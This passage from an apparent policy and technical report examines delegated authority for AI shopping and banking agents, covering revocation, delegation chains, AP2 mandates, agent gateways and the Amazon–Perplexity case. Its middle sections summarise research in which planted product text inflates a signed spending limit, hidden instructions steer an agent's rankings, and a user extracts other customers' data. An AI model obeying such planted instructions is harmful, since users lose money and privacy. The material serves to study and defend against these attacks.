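The withdrawal also takes time to reach the server that renews tokens. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) suggests budgeting for this with v(TTL + δ), where v is the rate of calls, TTL the token's lifetime and δ the delay. If the withdrawal takes 30 seconds to arrive, the five-minute token allows 20 × 5.5 = 110 calls at 20 calls a minute.

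For Ana, even five minutes may be too long, because a single call is enough to buy the ticket. The three main alternatives to short lifetimes are status lists, live checks and pushed notices. A status list is a signed file that services download from time to time to see which grants are still valid. At one bit per grant, a list of a million grants takes up 125 KB. With a live check, the service queries the issuer about the grant before each action. With pushed notices, the issuer notifies services as soon as a grant is withdrawn.

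| Method | Delay, with calls possible at 20 a minute | If the issuer is offline | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short lifetime | Until the token expires: 100 calls for five minutes | Agents can't renew, so work stops within minutes | The issuer sees when each agent is active |
| Status list | Until the service gets a new list: 200 calls if it does so every ten minutes | Services can use their last copy until it is too old | The issuer sees who downloads the list, but not which grant they look up |
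| Live check | Almost none | Services must refuse requests or take a risk | The issuer learns where and when the agent uses each grant |
| Pushed notice | Ten calls if it arrives in 30 seconds, but no protection until expiry if it never arrives | No new notices go out, and services keep accepting grants | The issuer must know which services might receive the grant |

The time intervals in the table are invented.

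A service can combine these methods. *Provable Authority* would let a company accept a recent status snapshot for a small, reversible payment to a known payee, but require a live check for a new payee or an irreversible payment. The snapshot can't be older than the shorter of two limits, one set for that level of risk and the other by the company's policy. If those limits were ten and five minutes, a seven-minute-old snapshot would fail. The company would also record the snapshot's age so that an auditor could later check whether it had been recent enough.

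The verifier duties listed in AP2's core specification don't include checking whether the user has withdrawn a mandate. The full AP2 documentation says the assistant should let users manage their active mandates, but if Ana cancelled a mandate that way, she would still depend on vendor A to stop the assistant from signing.

### Orders already under way

Even an immediate revocation can come too late. Suppose seller B accepts the assistant's order at 14:00 and takes payment at 14:05, but Ana withdraws her permission at 14:02. The payment would go through if her permission was last checked at 14:00, but another check just before payment would stop it. ChainIT's sequence therefore checks everything again before it issues the payment credential. In AP2, the credential provider could cancel the payment token at 14:02 if it knew about the withdrawal and chose to act.

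After seller B has taken the money, revoking the grant won't return it, so Ana needs a refund. Some effects can't be reversed at all. For example, if an agent has already copied a contract, removing its access doesn't delete the copy.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes similar problems in longer tasks. A message can sit in a queue after the user has withdrawn approval for it, and a delegated agent can keep working after the agent that assigned the work has changed its plan. Software therefore has to track pending actions and active delegated agents as well as the grant.

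### Withdrawing one link among many

Delegation makes it harder to decide whose authority should end when someone withdraws a permission. Suppose Ana's shopping assistant and travel assistant both use vendor E's ticket agent, which uses a seat-finding agent from vendor F. If the shopping assistant withdraws its permission, the ticket agent may still be working for the travel assistant.

Liu and colleagues propose a way to calculate which agents should stop:

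T(e) = reach(G) ∖ reach(G ∖ {e})

G is the network of delegations and e is the withdrawn link. An agent is in reach(G) if at least one unbroken path of delegations leads to it from a trusted starting point. The symbol ∖ means "without", so the formula gives the agents that must stop, which are those that had authority before the withdrawal but not after it. In Ana's case there are none, because both vendors' agents are still authorised through the travel assistant.

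Simpler methods can revoke too much or too little. One cuts off the ticket agent and every agent below it, which would interrupt the travel assistant's work. Liu and colleagues associate this method with a February draft of the Agent Passport System, in which each delegation has a single parent. Another cuts off only the agents in the records of the company that made the change. If only the shopping assistant used the ticket agent, the seat-finding agent should stop too, but this method could miss it because it belongs to vendor F.

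When several links are withdrawn at once, their effects have to be calculated together. If both assistants drop the ticket agent, it loses its authority, although either withdrawal alone would leave it active. A program that calculated the two results separately and then combined them would wrongly leave the agent active. In about 21% of 39,991 simulated groups of withdrawals, this shortcut missed at least one agent that should have lost its authority.

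For their main test, Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building systems of agents. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had authority from more than one source. They then replayed 1,960 withdrawals. Cutting off everything below the withdrawn link was correct in only 35.7% of cases, and staying within one company's records was correct in 49.0%. The formula was correct every time because the test used it to define the correct answer. The repeated runs were deterministic, so 25 is a better guide to the size of the test than 500. The workloads were controlled, so the percentages don't measure how often these errors would happen in commercial use.

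A service can check which agents should stop after a revocation without asking a central authority. It needs signed records of the delegations and withdrawals, plus a signed list of every agent that had authority. In a network of 2,000 agents, calculating which ones should stop took about 2 milliseconds and verifying the proof took 464 milliseconds, mostly because of the signatures. Services would do this when a revocation arrives, not on every call.

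The formula assumes that any surviving path gives an agent enough authority. Suppose the shopping assistant allowed the ticket agent to spend $120, and the travel assistant allowed it only $40. After losing the larger permission, the ticket agent would still be active, but its limit should fall to $40. Liu and colleagues say that a different calculation is needed when authority depends on the path. They also leave another system to deliver revocations, so a service that hasn't yet received one will calculate the wrong result from old records.

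## What can go wrong when the grant is valid?

Suppose the band plays on both Saturday and Sunday, and Ana wants to go on Saturday. On Friday afternoon her assistant buys a ticket for Sunday. The signatures are valid, the order arrived before the deadline, the price is $138 and seller B is on her list. Any of these mistakes could explain the wrong ticket:

- **The limits didn't express what she wanted.** The assistant misread her request and put the code for Sunday's show in her mandate.
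- **She didn't understand the limits.** The consent screen described a ticket for "the weekend shows", and Ana assumed that meant Saturday.
- **The assistant chose badly within the limits.** Ana preferred Saturday but could manage Sunday, so her mandate allowed both. Saturday tickets were available at the same price, and the assistant still chose Sunday.
- **The record doesn't match what happened.** The mandates and the receipt specify Saturday, but seller B's system issued a ticket for Sunday.

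Checking the signatures again wouldn't reveal any of these mistakes. They can happen even when both companies interpret the limits the same way and nobody uses the grant twice.

### When the limits are wrong before anyone signs

AP2's mandates protect a purchase from changes after signing. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) examines what can go wrong before signing in AP2 version 0.2. An assistant drafts a mandate from product descriptions, price quotes and messages from other agents, and the signature covers none of this material.

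In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera for no more than $50 and leaves the agent to buy it. A dishonest merchant supplies product terms and price data that make a higher limit look routine. The agent drafts a mandate with a limit of $80 and no list of permitted payees. A second agent should warn the user about such changes, but an update to its instructions has made it too lenient. The user sees the higher limit described as headroom for the checkout, gets no warning and approves it. The merchant then charges $80 for the camera, and the payment passes because it's within the signed limit.

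This can work even if the consent screen hides nothing. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the screen's software show the exact maximum, point out when there is no payee list, and refuse a maximum above the user's own limit. The last check would protect Ana's $150 limit if the software got the figure from her and not from the assistant's summary. Her preference for Saturday would be harder to protect if she had only implied it.

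No complete public AP2 deployment was available, so Aviv and colleagues built their own test system. They catalogued 48 threats, rated eight as high risk, and covered those eight in five demonstrations. The demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but the paper reports no success rates. Eight independent experts also scored some of the threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same severity band as the original rating, which is good evidence that the scoring is consistent.

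The researchers also built a scanner for these weaknesses in AP2 software, which found between 50% and 100% of the applicable threats, depending on how the test system was arranged. When several agents shared the shopping task, the scanner missed the threat of misleading text entering an agent's context, which is central to the camera example.

### Whether people understand what they approve

The camera buyer is a scripted character, so the demonstration doesn't show how many real people would question an $80 ceiling. That probably depends partly on how many other requests they have to approve. South's white paper warned that an analyst asked to approve hundreds of changes would soon stop reading them (section 2).

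One response is to ask users for approval less often. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes several systems that try to do this. Janus applies the user's standing rules first and passes only the remaining actions to a permission assistant that can consult the user. Prudentia guides the agent's planning to avoid unnecessary approval requests. Another design lets people save decisions to allow, refuse or ask again, based on an action's consequences.

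With fewer approval requests, people could give more attention to the ones that matter, but a standing rule can misstate what someone wants. If Ana told her assistant to always buy concert tickets under $150, she might never see the screen where she would have noticed that the concert was on a Sunday.

### When the assistant chooses badly within the limits

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested whether a seller could influence an AP2 agent's choice of product. They built a shopping system of four agents, all running Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, and gave it the same request for outdoor basketball shoes each time.

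With ordinary product descriptions, the system ranked products sensibly in all ten trials. When one product's description contained hidden instructions, that product came first in all ten trials. In six, the ranking clearly contradicted what the shopper had asked for. In the other four, the product partly matched the request, so it's less clear how much the instructions mattered.

In another ten trials, a malicious user tried to persuade the system to reveal other customers' stored data. The system revealed it in two trials and partially attempted to in three others.

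The small study tested one model on one shopping request, with instructions written by hand. With only ten trials, the true rate of data exposure could plausibly be between about 3% and 56%. Debi and colleagues measured which product ranked first, but not whether anyone bought it. They tested a process in which the user still had to approve the basket and the payment.

According to Aviv and colleagues, that study tested AP2 version 0.1. Version 0.2 adds purchases while the user is away and better protection against reuse, but neither change stops a product description from influencing the assistant. A bad ranking could do more harm under version 0.2, because the assistant may pay for a seat before Ana sees which one it chose. Her list of acceptable tickets would still apply, so a seller could steer the assistant towards the worst seat on the list but couldn't sell it one that isn't listed.

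Other models may be harder to manipulate. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) cites a competition in which 13 leading models faced 272,000 attacks. Every model complied with some of them, and the attacks' success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. The paper also cites a benchmark in which the rates for six leading models were between 13% and 43%.

### How permitted actions combine into a forbidden result

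Suppose Ana lets her assistant read her email to find out where her friends are sitting, and also lets it write to ticket sellers. Each permission is reasonable, but together they would let a manipulated assistant send her private email to a stranger. A system that checks each action separately would approve both reading the email and sending the message.

Muruaga proposes a gateway that remembers what the agent has already done. It keeps a set H of the types of action taken during the session and a set X of pairs that must not occur together. It refuses an action of type t if:

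∃ h ∈ H such that {h, t} ∈ X

This means some earlier action forms a forbidden pair with the new one. If X contains the pair "read private email" and "send a message outside", the assistant can't write to a seller after reading Ana's email.

An attacker might get around this by adding a step, such as copying the email to a shared file and then sending the file to a colleague's account, so that no two actions form a forbidden pair. The gateway therefore also has a list of longer forbidden sequences and refuses any action that would complete one, even if the agent did other things in between.

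Muruaga proves that the pair rule prevents every forbidden result if each result requires at least one pair in X, the gateway decides on actions one at a time, and the rules stay fixed during the session. Writing a complete list is the hard part. When Muruaga removed one pair in a benchmark, the rate of successful data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%.

The list can also block useful work. If Ana's assistant reads a friend's seat number in an email and asks seller B for the seat beside it, it uses the same two types of action as the theft. Muruaga's design lets Ana's declared task exempt a pair in advance, but then the list no longer protects her from thefts that use that pair.

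The gateway's memory covers only one session. In one of Muruaga's own tests, an attack got past the gateway by reading the data in one session and sending it in another. The problem would be worse between vendors. If vendor A's assistant read the email and vendor E's ticket agent wrote to the seller, each company would have half of the history. Seller B would have none of it, and a valid grant for the order wouldn't supply it. As with a shared spending limit, somebody would have to keep a common record.

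### What Bounded Agents blocked

Muruaga alone built the system, wrote its rules and ran the tests. The main security test assumed that an attacker already controlled the model. It used 609 pairs of a user task and an attack from AgentDojo, a public benchmark, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model. The test software inserted the attacker's action after the agent's first legitimate action.

With the gateway, the success rate of attempts to send data or money to an attacker fell from between 75% and 100%, depending on the setting, to zero. The rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive actions and from 90.5% to 12.1% for other manipulation. Of the 18 attacks that still worked, 14 used the same type of action as one the task required, such as adding an event to a calendar.

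The same weakness was clearer on another benchmark, InjecAgent. The gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data but let through 60.4% of the 510 attacks that caused harm directly. Those attacks needed only one permitted action, so the gateway had no combination of actions to detect.

Muruaga measured the effect on legitimate work using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and all 949 task and attack combinations in AgentDojo. The share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed human approval. It fell by 8.6 points when software gave the approval in place of a person, so the smaller loss assumes that somebody is always available to answer.

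Before the final runs, Muruaga also corrected software errors and unworkable rules that had blocked legitimate tasks, so a company setting up the gateway for the first time could see more of its legitimate tasks blocked than those runs did. The checks took no more than 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of cases on an idle laptop, not counting time spent on the model or the network.

### Checking where a payment detail came from

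A single harmful action often differs from a legitimate one only in a detail, such as who receives the money. AgentCap, another system for controlling agents, checks the source of that detail. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a gateway that handles each action as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action and states its purpose.
2. The gateway's policy software checks that the purpose is allowed for this tool, that the agent has completed any required earlier steps, and that the action wouldn't create a forbidden combination.
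3. The software also checks that sensitive details, such as the payee, have support from a trusted source. The user's request counts as one, but text on a web page normally doesn't.
4. If everything passes, the software signs a short-lived permission for the action. In the paper's banking example, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and works once.
5. The gateway verifies the permission before it forwards the action to the tool.

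The gateway blocks a payment if the account number appears only in a document the assistant has read, but the payment can go ahead if Ana gave the number herself.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on the same two benchmarks as Muruaga, but let the model decide whether to follow the planted instructions. The last column shows the drop in the agent's task completion rate, in percentage points, measured without an attack.

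| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | Attacks that succeeded with AgentCap | Drop in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 5.9 points |

AgentDojo has 97 tasks without an attack, so the drops there are three and seven tasks. On InjecAgent they are about six and three out of 51. The paper also claims that AgentCap preserved all legitimate operations, but this applies only to a few small scenarios that its authors designed. Issuing and verifying a permission took about 0.15 milliseconds in total.

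The researchers wrote the rules themselves, using the benchmarks' descriptions of tools and user tasks. They fixed the rules before the AgentDojo tests and included none that matched particular attacks. But a company usually can't see its customers' requests in advance, so its rules might fit less well. Each result also comes from a single run. Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o only changed the text of an answer, which a gateway for tools can't prevent. Others used details that the rules left unprotected.

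Both papers also tested Progent, an older system that restricts which tools an agent can use and how. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao had a language model write Progent's rules during each task. Progent completed 59.64% of AgentDojo tasks under attack with GPT-4o, compared with 74.88% for AgentCap. Muruaga wrote Progent's rules by hand, and it blocked every attack and completed about as many tasks as the new gateway. The tests used different models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that who writes the limits may matter as much as how software enforces them.

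### When the authorised action isn't the one that happens

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. With one, Ana's assistant could prove to seller B that an order met her limits without disclosing her $150 ceiling. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, propose a design in which the proof covers four conditions together:

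- The agent knows the secret behind its public identifier.
- The request matches a published hash.
- The circumstances, such as the current session, match another hash.
- The request and the agent's private information satisfy the policy.

The service separately checks that the proof is recent and that nobody has used it before.

The proof of concept dates from July 2026, with a journal version in September. It ties a proof to an agent and a planned set of actions, but not to the circumstances. Over 20 runs, preparing the data took an average of 62 milliseconds, making the proof took 352, and verifying it took 309. These times include starting the programs. The total of about 0.7 seconds would hardly matter for one concert ticket, but it would add up for an agent that needed a new proof for each of hundreds of actions.

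Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández built and timed the prototype themselves and haven't had its cryptographic design independently audited. They don't report what share of attacks it blocked or how much work was lost, so the prototype can't be compared with the two gateways on either measure.

They also state formally why even a perfect proof isn't enough:

Verify(q_auth, π) = 1 ⇏ q_exec = q_auth

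Here π is the proof, q_auth is the request it covers, and q_exec is the request that the software carries out. The crossed arrow means "does not imply". A valid proof shows that the policy allowed a particular request, but the software creates the proof before the action, and the proof can't control the action itself. The assistant could prove that it may buy a Saturday ticket and then order one for Sunday.

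Seller B can catch that substitution by comparing the order with the hash in the proof. After the check, it could still make a mistake in its own system, or the circumstances could change, for example if the Saturday show moved to another hall. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández suggest protected hardware or verifiable receipts as further evidence of what the software did. But a receipt signed by seller B would only be seller B's account, and Ana might not discover the error until she looked at her ticket.

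### Does a valid grant limit the damage and leave evidence?

Even so, supporters of signed grants can argue that a grant limits the damage and shows who was responsible. In an undated post, PayPal, a partner in AP2, says cryptographic audit trails are designed to provide verifiable evidence for disputes and to keep accountability with the user, the merchant or the card issuer, not the agent.

The evidence partly supports the claim about damage. In the camera example, the merchant could charge at most $80, so the user overspent by $30 rather than losing everything in the account. A stolen password would not have limited the loss this way. Muruaga also proves that, under the proposed rules, no agent can reach more resources than the agent that delegated work to it, although it may reach just as many.

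But a limit restricts only what it measures, so Ana's price ceiling wouldn't prevent the data exposure that Debi and colleagues observed or the purchase of a ticket for the wrong night. The best experimental results come from gateways, where one operator writes the rules and checks every action. These results are good evidence for enforcing limits outside the language model, but the experiments don't test a grant that an unrelated seller has to check. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave secure delegation between independently run agents and servers to future work.

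The claim about evidence is weaker when the limits themselves are wrong. The camera buyer signed a mandate for $80, so the record would help the merchant. AP2 allows verified mandates and receipts to serve as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw, but they don't include the product terms that led the agent to propose the higher ceiling. Aviv and colleagues recommend recording where such text came from and which version of its instructions the agent was using.

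They also describe a payment platform that keeps many merchants' records together and signs everything in its own name. If it releases one merchant's customer data to another, the audit trail identifies only the platform, which falls short of the accountability PayPal describes.

Ana's records could still help her find out why she has a Sunday ticket. If her mandate allows only Saturday, the mistake came after she signed. If it allows both nights, the assistant chose Sunday. If it allows only Sunday, either the assistant misread her request or she asked for the wrong night, and she would need a copy of her original request to tell which.

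## Must a service honour a grant that its customer signed?

Suppose the limits in Ana's grant are right, seller C understands them and can verify her signature, and nobody has used the grant before. Seller C still turns the order down because it doesn't sell to software.

Ana's signature lets the assistant spend her money and use her name, but only seller C can give it permission to enter seller C's systems. If Ana sent a friend to a shop with her card and a signed note, the note would show that he could buy for her, but the shop could still refuse to serve him. The two permissions are easier to confuse online, because an assistant logged in to Ana's account appears to have both.

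A business can usually refuse to deal with a customer's chosen helper unless a law or contract requires it to accept them. US courts have begun to consider whether websites can use anti-hacking law to keep agents out. European banking law provides an example of how a duty to let in a customer's helper can work.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products weren't authorised to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

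On 9 March 2026 a federal district court issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues, barring the assistant from Amazon's site. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that the district court considered it decisive that Amazon had not given permission, whether or not the customers had. The court relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision about a company that worked through Facebook members' accounts. According to *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026), under that decision the company needed Facebook's permission as well as the members' once Facebook had told it to stop.

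The injunction never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had put it on hold by 17 March, the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out how the court reasoned:

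1. When a user asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
2. Those servers send back instructions on how to navigate the page.
3. Only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon, so Perplexity's servers never enter Amazon's systems.
4. The CFAA applies to a person who accesses a computer. However advanced the assistant is, it is a tool, so it can't be that person.
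5. The user is therefore the one who accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help.

The court was also concerned that a ruling for Amazon could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for asking an agent to shop.

### What the court left undecided

The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its two anti-hacking claims on the evidence so far. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) and Cooley identify several questions it didn't settle:

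- Whether Perplexity had authorisation. The court never reached this question, because it found that Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon at all.
- Whether Amazon had proved the financial loss of at least $5,000 that the CFAA requires.
- Whether a company would be accessing a website if it controlled its agent more closely, or if its own servers contacted the site.
- Whether Perplexity could be liable under contract law or tort law, which covers other civil wrongs.

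The court added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. The law professor Eric Goldman quotes the footnote in comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). *Power Ventures* also remains good law. According to Wu, the court treated *Power Ventures* as a case about authorisation, and authorisation matters only after a plaintiff has shown that the defendant accessed the site. So an agent that connects from its maker's own servers may still need permission from both the user and the service.

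The case didn't involve a signed grant. The assistant worked inside the customer's logged-in browser and, by Amazon's account, didn't disclose that it was an agent. The court therefore had no reason to consider whether a shop must act on valid proof of its customer's permission. Even a final victory for Perplexity on these claims would establish only that it hadn't broken anti-hacking law, and wouldn't oblige Amazon to make its site work for the assistant.

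Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* quotes Amazon as complaining that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability "to set the terms" on which agents enter. The court refused Amazon's request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the district court on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) observes that Amazon was now relying on contract law. On 1 December, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that the judge had narrowed the amended lawsuit but allowed claims about the assistant on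 iPhones and iPads to proceed. Amazon still has to prove those claims.

A contract claim could be awkward for Amazon because its rules on agents are addressed to its own customers. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* suggests that the customers, if anyone, are breaking them. Amazon's terms let it close the account of a customer who uses an agent in breach of its rules, but Wu found no evidence in the record that it had closed any over Perplexity's assistant. Ana could therefore lose her account even if she is safe from a hacking claim.

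### Blocking an agent without going to court

On 20 September, less than seven weeks after the appeals court's ruling, Amazon began blocking Muse, a personal assistant made by Meta. Constantin reports that users saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent had violated Amazon's conditions. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse.

Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details and scrapes account data. A signed grant could deal with the first complaint, and Muse wouldn't need the login details if Amazon accepted the grant in their place. But Amazon also wants agents to respect a business's decision on whether to take part, as it says delivery apps do with restaurants, and a better credential wouldn't change that demand. According to Wu, Amazon's own agent, "Buy for Me", completes purchases on other retailers' sites.

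The August ruling may also help Meta less than it helped Perplexity. In a statement quoted by Global News, Meta describes Muse as running on a dedicated computer in the cloud. If that computer contacts Amazon directly, a court could decide that Meta is the one accessing the site.

Wu thinks the location of the software is a poor test, since agents are moving to their makers' servers anyway. He would have courts ask whose errand the agent is running. An agent carrying out its user's task would be presumed to have the user's right of access, unless its maker used the session for its own purposes, such as a separate commercial project. Wu acknowledges the objection that the website never sees the instruction that defines the errand. A signed grant could help by showing Amazon what the customer had asked for. But Wu's rule concerns only the CFAA, so it wouldn't oblige Amazon to accept a grant.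 Amazon could still block the agent by technical means or enforce its contracts.

### What the banks did in October

Banks took similar steps within weeks of Muse's launch. The National Law Review describes the positions of JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab, Citigroup and Wells Fargo. EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts* covers other US banks. Global News and MoneySense's *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026) cover Canada.

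| Institution | Position on outside agents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Announced on 13 October that they may not act inside customers' accounts or log in with customers' credentials | Read-only data through open-banking companies such as Plaid, but no payments |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents that try to move money, 10 to 20 times a week | Is developing connections that let agents read information but not move money |
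| Citigroup | Doesn't let them log in to accounts or make transactions | Limited read-only access through certain open-banking companies |
| Wells Fargo | No outright block, but new terms from 24 November | Use at the customer's own risk, which the bank can limit or end at any time |
| Bank of America | Warns customers not to give them login details | No ban reported |
| PNC | Bans them from making transactions, under terms effective in December | Transactions that the bank specifically permits |
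| Ally, Citizens | Warn customers that they may be responsible for what an agent does | Use at the customer's own risk |
| TD | Blocks them from banking information that requires a login | Describes the block as lasting while it puts safeguards in place |
| RBC | Blocks them from online banking and other services that require a login | No exception in its statement |
| BMO | Doesn't let them use its digital services or make transactions | No exception in its statement |
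| CIBC | Doesn't support them opening or accessing accounts | No exception in its statement |
| Scotiabank | Will limit their access | Hasn't specified the limits |
| National Bank | Is monitoring them | No ban announced |

Many of these policies target agents that use a customer's login. The National Law Review explains that such an agent looks like the customer to the bank's systems. It has all the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate record of what it did. It also defeats multi-factor authentication, which is supposed to show that the customer is present. La Opinión's *Los bancos empiezan a cerrarles la puerta a los agentes* points out that the bank also can't check what the customer asked the agent to do, or prove afterwards which transactions the customer had authorised.

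Signed grants are meant to solve most of these problems. A bank that received a grant from Ana could tell her assistant apart from her, read her limits and keep the document as evidence. The banks also worry that criminals will manipulate an agent through planted instructions. A grant would only limit the damage from such an attack.

### Security or deposits?

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has warned that agents could automatically move people's savings to wherever they earn the most. The National Law Review cites his comparison of checking accounts, which pay about 0.1% on average, with alternatives that pay 3.3% to 5%. On $10,000, a saver would earn $330 to $500 a year instead of $10. By one estimate, this could cost banks $47 billion a year.

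The two motives are hard to separate because moving money is both the most dangerous thing an agent can do in an account and the most expensive for the bank. A bank with either motive could still allow read-only access. An agent with that access can tell Ana that her savings earn almost nothing, but she has to move them herself.

Some evidence supports the security explanation. La Opinión cites a Reuters report that several US banks are tightening controls on agents they built themselves, giving them defined permissions and keeping passwords and activity logs separate from the agents. A wish to protect deposits wouldn't explain this, since a bank's own agent is unlikely to send its customers to a competitor. A better test would be whether banks still refused an agent that could show a signed approval for each payment. The objections about impersonation and missing records would then be much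 weaker, so a bank that still refused would find it harder to cite security as the reason.

The investor David Sacks argues that banks should support agents directed by their users. The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026) quotes him as saying that most of the reported activity was customers sharing their logins, which may break a bank's terms but isn't a cyberattack. He still calls read-only access a sensible interim step and says banks should be careful about letting agents move money with a customer's credentials.

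### What Ana's $150 limit is worth under the new terms

Under JPMorgan Chase's updated agreement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything the agent does, according to The National Law Review. The bank will treat the agent's instructions as the customer's own. It also prohibits customers from sharing their logins, so a customer who shares one breaks that rule and also takes on the risk.

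Wells Fargo allows agents, but the result is much the same. Its new terms treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer, and the bank accepts no duty to monitor agents.

Suppose Ana gives her assistant her bank login and tells it to spend no more than $150, but it sends $400 to a ticket seller. Under either agreement, the bank can treat the $400 payment as hers, because her limit was an arrangement with vendor A that the bank never agreed to enforce. A signed grant in the assistant's files wouldn't change that. If the bank had seen the grant, it could hardly claim under apparent authority, the doctrine from section 1, that it reasonably believed the assistant could spend $400. Under the new terms, the bank doesn't need to make that claim, because they cover everything the agent does.

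The grant could still help Ana in a claim against vendor A, because it would show that the assistant exceeded its instructions. Whether she recovered the money would depend on vendor A's terms. She would be better off paying through a system such as AP2, where the credential provider checks the limit before any money moves.

According to EURweb, consumer protection law may affect these disputes, so a warning in a bank's terms doesn't automatically make the customer responsible for every loss. The main federal rule on electronic transfers, Regulation E, limits what customers lose to unauthorised transfers. But if a customer gave someone the means of access, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorised.

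It isn't obvious how that applies to software. If courts borrowed the Ninth Circuit's reasoning and treated the assistant as Ana's tool, the $400 payment would look even more like her own act. The reasoning that protected Perplexity could then leave its users with the losses. In his comments on the ruling, Goldman also asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users.

Ana also needs a way to withdraw her permission. If a bank relies on customers to report withdrawals, the National Law Review advises it to have staff record the agent's name and provider, and to be able to replace login details and reset registered devices. If Ana's agents all use her password, replacing it cuts them all off at once.

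### Services that admit agents on their own terms

Other companies let agents in through a channel they choose. American Express is an authorised connection in Muse, and according to Sacks, users can grant, limit and revoke that access. Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, has launched "Agentic Storefronts", where agents can find products and check out through Shopify's systems. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe have published the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which lets a merchant sell through an agent and remain the legal seller. Wu gives both as examples of a move towards negotiated access.

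In these arrangements, the business has agreed in advance to deal with agents and decides which actions to offer them. Mastercard's guide for sellers, described in section 3, follows the same pattern. Ana's limits are useful there because participating sellers have already agreed to check them.

Read-only open banking is the most restricted version. Ana can let an assistant see her balance without giving it her password, but the assistant can't buy her ticket. If the bank later added payments, it would also decide how much an agent could spend and what proof the agent had to show.

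Negotiated access favours companies that others want to deal with. Meta can ask American Express for a connection, but a small vendor that asks may not get an answer. Meta is also developing Poppy, a protocol that would let a company see when a personal agent is acting for one of its customers. This would meet Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves, but also make agents easier to block.

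### When the law compels acceptance

The European Union already requires banks to accept some helpers that their customers choose. Its second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), adopted in 2015, gives people the right to use outside companies to read their online payment accounts or start payments from them. The bank can't insist on having a contract with the outside company first. If Ana had a European account and used such a company to pay seller B, the payment would work roughly like this:

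1. The company gets a licence from a national regulator, then identifies itself to the bank with a digital certificate.
2. Ana asks the company to pay seller B €138.
3. The bank asks Ana to confirm the payment, for example with a fingerprint in its app. This produces a code that is valid only for that amount and that payee.
4. The bank makes the payment as if Ana had ordered it directly.

The code in step 3 works much like a per-action grant, because it becomes invalid if anyone changes the amount or the payee. The bank may block the outside company only for objective, documented reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access, and it has to report the block to the regulator. If Ana disputes a payment as unauthorised, the bank normally has to refund her at once. It can then recover the money from the company if the company was responsible.

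PSD2 is a precedent for making a business accept its customer's chosen helper, but it wouldn't make other vendors honour Ana's grant. Only licensed companies may access accounts under PSD2, so vendor A would need a licence or a licensed partner even if Ana's signature was valid. The law covers only payment accounts. It could help her assistant pay for the ticket, but seller C could still refuse to sell one. The bank must also normally get Ana's confirmation for each payment, with exceptions such as small amounts and some repeated payments, which makes the system a poor fit for an assistant that buys while she is away.

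The European rules settle some matters that the grant formats mostly leave open, including who may present a request, when a bank may refuse it and who pays when something goes wrong. Banks would have good reason to oppose a law that only required services to honour any valid signature, because it would leave them exposed to every badly run agent whose user had signed something.

### The US rule on financial data

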